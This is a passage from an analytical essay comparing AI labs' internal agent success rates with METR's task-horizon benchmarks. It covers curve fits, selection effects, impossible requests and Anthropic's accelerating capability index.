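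Chance differences between sessions add further uncertainty. Even with 1,000 independent sessions in each bin and month, the change in slope would be only about one and a half times its standard error. If the slope was really 0.6 in both months, the 50% horizon in the best-fitting curves rises from 40 minutes to 2.6 hours and the 80% horizon from 8 to 31 minutes. Both would double every 3.6 months, the same rate as in METR's updated chart.

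The fitted curves also cross at about 8 minutes, which implies that the October agents were worse than the March agents on shorter tasks. That is hard to believe, so the curve through the two points can't be right for every task length.

Results on shorter tasks help decide between these possibilities. For tasks of 15 to 30 minutes in October, the two-point curve predicts 77% success and the curve with a slope of 0.6 predicts 85%. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam used OpenAI's charts to estimate an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. This matches the two-point curve, but he had adjusted his estimate upwards, so the unadjusted figure must be even shorter. His estimate supports a flatter curve in October and suggests that the 31-minute horizon from the 0.6 slope is too long.

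### Google's chart and Naam's argument

Google DeepMind published its chart when it released its Gemini Argon model. According to Naam, the chart resembles OpenAI's but covers only one period, so it can't show how fast the horizon is growing. He puts the 80% horizon inside Google at about nine minutes. The difference from OpenAI's 16 minutes doesn't show that Google's agents are weaker, because he adjusted OpenAI's figure and the two companies' researchers may delegate different work.

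Naam compares both figures with what METR's chart would lead one to expect. He converts each company's ECI score into an 80% horizon with the rule of thumb of five points to a doubling. Multiplying his internal horizons by the gaps he reports gives the benchmark estimates:

| Company | Internal 80% horizon | Estimate from benchmarks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 minutes | About 9 hours | 33-fold |
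| Google | 9 minutes | About 6 hours | 41-fold |

He finds a gap of more than 100-fold for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI would by now complete software tasks that take people months. Its authors have since revised their forecasts, and Naam acknowledges that they had expected real tasks to give shorter horizons than METR's.

If the gap stayed constant at 33-fold and horizons doubled every four months, long horizons in real research would arrive about 20 months later than METR's chart suggests. More importantly, Naam claims that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

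Those four months cover only about one doubling at METR's rate, so a modest error in either month could hide it. March to October is a better test because it is longer. According to the Russian-language article, OpenAI's internal version of ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At five points per doubling, horizons should have grown 3.8-fold between March and October. OpenAI's 80% horizon grew 1.3-fold in the two-point fit, so the gap nearly tripled. Its 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, so that gap widened by less than half. With a constant slope of 0.6, neither gap would have widened.

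The evidence for a growing gap therefore depends mainly on OpenAI's curve flattening. Naam's reading of the charts makes the flattening more believable, but the size of the change is still very uncertain.

### How much of the gap comes from the choice of human

METR's times come from people who are new to the code, while OpenAI's may be for people who already know it. The September report describes difficulty as the estimated time a human would take, without specifying how well that person knows the project. If the estimates are for OpenAI's own researchers, they are much shorter than METR's would be for the same work.

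Naam allows for a difference of up to tenfold but argues that this is too small to explain the gap. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, or 64 to 93 minutes longer. The table below converts OpenAI's October horizons into newcomers' time using both the ratio and the added minutes. Its 50% comparison uses the 40-hour work week reported for recent models on METR's longer tasks.

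| | 80% horizon | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from METR's measures | About 9 hours | About 40 hours |
| OpenAI's internal horizon | 16 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Gap as measured | 33-fold | 18-fold |
| Gap if newcomers take 5 to 18 times as long | 2- to 7-fold | 1- to 4-fold |
| Gap if newcomers take 64 to 93 minutes longer | 5- to 7-fold | 11- to 12-fold |

At 80% success, familiarity with the code could account for most of the gap under either conversion. At 50%, it could account for nearly all of the gap or less than half, depending on the conversion. Both conversions are based on only four issues from METR's own repository.

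But familiarity can't explain all the growth in the gap. A constant factor wouldn't change the growth rate, and adding a fixed amount would make the internal horizons grow even more slowly, because the addition is a larger share of a short task than of a long one.

### Requests that no agent could complete

METR checks that its tasks are clear and possible, but researchers sometimes give an agent a vague request or ask for something the available tools can't do. Naam raised OpenAI's horizon to allow for such requests and for tool errors, and says his conclusions hardly change.

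A simple calculation gives a larger effect. Suppose that a share a of requests is impossible and that agents follow METR's curve on the rest:

observed success rate = (1 − a) × success rate on possible tasks

Dividing OpenAI's four percentages by 1 − a and fitting the curve again gives:

| Impossible requests | 50% horizon, March to October | Doubling time | 80% horizon, March to October | Doubling time |
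|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 minutes to 2.2 hours | 5.0 months | 13 to 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 10% | 60 minutes to 3.0 hours | 4.4 months | 15 to 26 minutes | 9 months |
| 20% | 72 minutes to 4.1 hours | 3.9 months | 19 to 44 minutes | 6 months |

If one request in five were impossible, the October 80% horizon would be nearly three times as long, and the two doubling times would be much closer together. OpenAI's published rates don't show what share of requests is impossible. Naam's adjusted figure of 16 minutes suggests that agents do worse on short tasks than this calculation assumes, so 44 minutes is probably too long. The table still shows that the 80% horizon can rise slowly because some requests are impossible, as well as because agents improve slowly.

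Code that passes tests is also easier to produce than code that a colleague would accept. METR's *Notes*, a page of informal research updates, reports that when agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified issues passed the tests, the projects' maintainers would still have rejected about half of them. If they rejected half at every task length, an agent with an 80% success rate on the tests would satisfy them only 40% of the time and would have no 80% horizon by their standard. This supports Naam's view that real work gives shorter horizons, provided that OpenAI's classifier measures success more by a colleague's standard than by the standard of an automated test.

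### Which tasks researchers hand over

Researchers presumably avoid giving agents tasks they expect the agents to fail. If so, the success rates are higher than they would be across all research engineering, and Naam's gap is too small.

In a February update on its study of software developers' productivity, METR (2026) found evidence of strong selection of this kind. Developers chose their tasks, but the study could require them to do a task without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. OpenAI's researchers probably also decide what to delegate based on what they know AI can do.

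Selection could also make agents look worse on short tasks. Explaining a ten-minute task to an agent may take almost as long as doing it, so a researcher may delegate only the awkward ones. This would flatten the success curve and shorten the 80% horizon even if agents do ordinary short tasks well.

The mix of tasks also changes over time. OpenAI warns that part of the improvement since March may come from what researchers choose to delegate. Between January and August, agents did notably more monitoring of runs and technical help, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates. Suppose a bin at first contained only work on serving code, which succeeds 25% of the time. If monitoring, which succeeds 79% of the time, grew to 39% of the bin, the average success rate would rise to 46% without agents getting better at either.

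Such a large shift in seven months seems unlikely. OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. If they gave agents harder work as the models improved, the success rates instead understate the improvement. Sorting by length removes only part of this effect, because tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty.

### Whether 80% is the right standard

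An 80% horizon suits work that nobody will check closely, but OpenAI's researchers usually run several agents at once and can discard what fails. In October, each researcher's agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per calendar day, and more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at the same time. In a small internal poll reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

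As in RE-Bench, several attempts can make up for a low success rate. If three attempts at a 2–4 hour task were independent, at least one would succeed 84% of the time. The benefit is smaller in practice because real attempts tend to fail on the same tasks. An agent can therefore be very useful on tasks much longer than its 80% horizon.

Even an 80% success rate may be too lenient a threshold for forecasting research without human supervision, because an agent that works alone has to complete many tasks in a row, and one unnoticed error can spoil the later ones. The 50% figures better describe current AI assistance, while Naam's 80% figures are more relevant to claims about full automation.

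### Faster progress on Anthropic's index

METR found that AECI, Anthropic's own version of ECI, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. This appears to contradict Naam's picture of slow progress.

The estimate draws on models that outsiders have not seen. The Indian Express reports that these include Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic's earlier estimate, which excluded the newest internal models, was about 1.7, according to the newsletter thezvi, which quotes METR's report at length.

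Readers can check little of this because Anthropic removed details from METR's roughly 100-page report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive.

The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a lower figure, as Rodriguez explains in *AI is now building AI twice as fast*. Ord argues that Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a single jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. METR tried different statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models, and almost every version gave a figure near two. METR also says the removed evidence made it take that figure more seriously. Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has passed the point of making two years' progress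 in one, a claim based partly on what it expects from its next models.

A capability index measures something different from a horizon, and a model can gain many points on AECI's well-specified tasks without becoming much more reliable on the unclear requests and large codebases of everyday research. OpenAI's index, for example, kept rising quickly while the company's internal 80% horizon seems to have grown slowly.

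The two findings also cover different periods. OpenAI's November rates begin in March 2026, five months after the apparent change at Anthropic, so they can't show whether OpenAI's internal horizons began growing faster at the same time. Google's data cover only one period, so they can't show this for Google either.

A short 80% horizon also does not rule out faster research. One Anthropic researcher said people can find promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which work. This approach can work even if most attempts fail, provided each attempt uses few resources and a person can recognise a good result.

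The index could understate progress on harder work. According to Rodriguez, METR points out that AI's scores on mathematics tests have not started rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.
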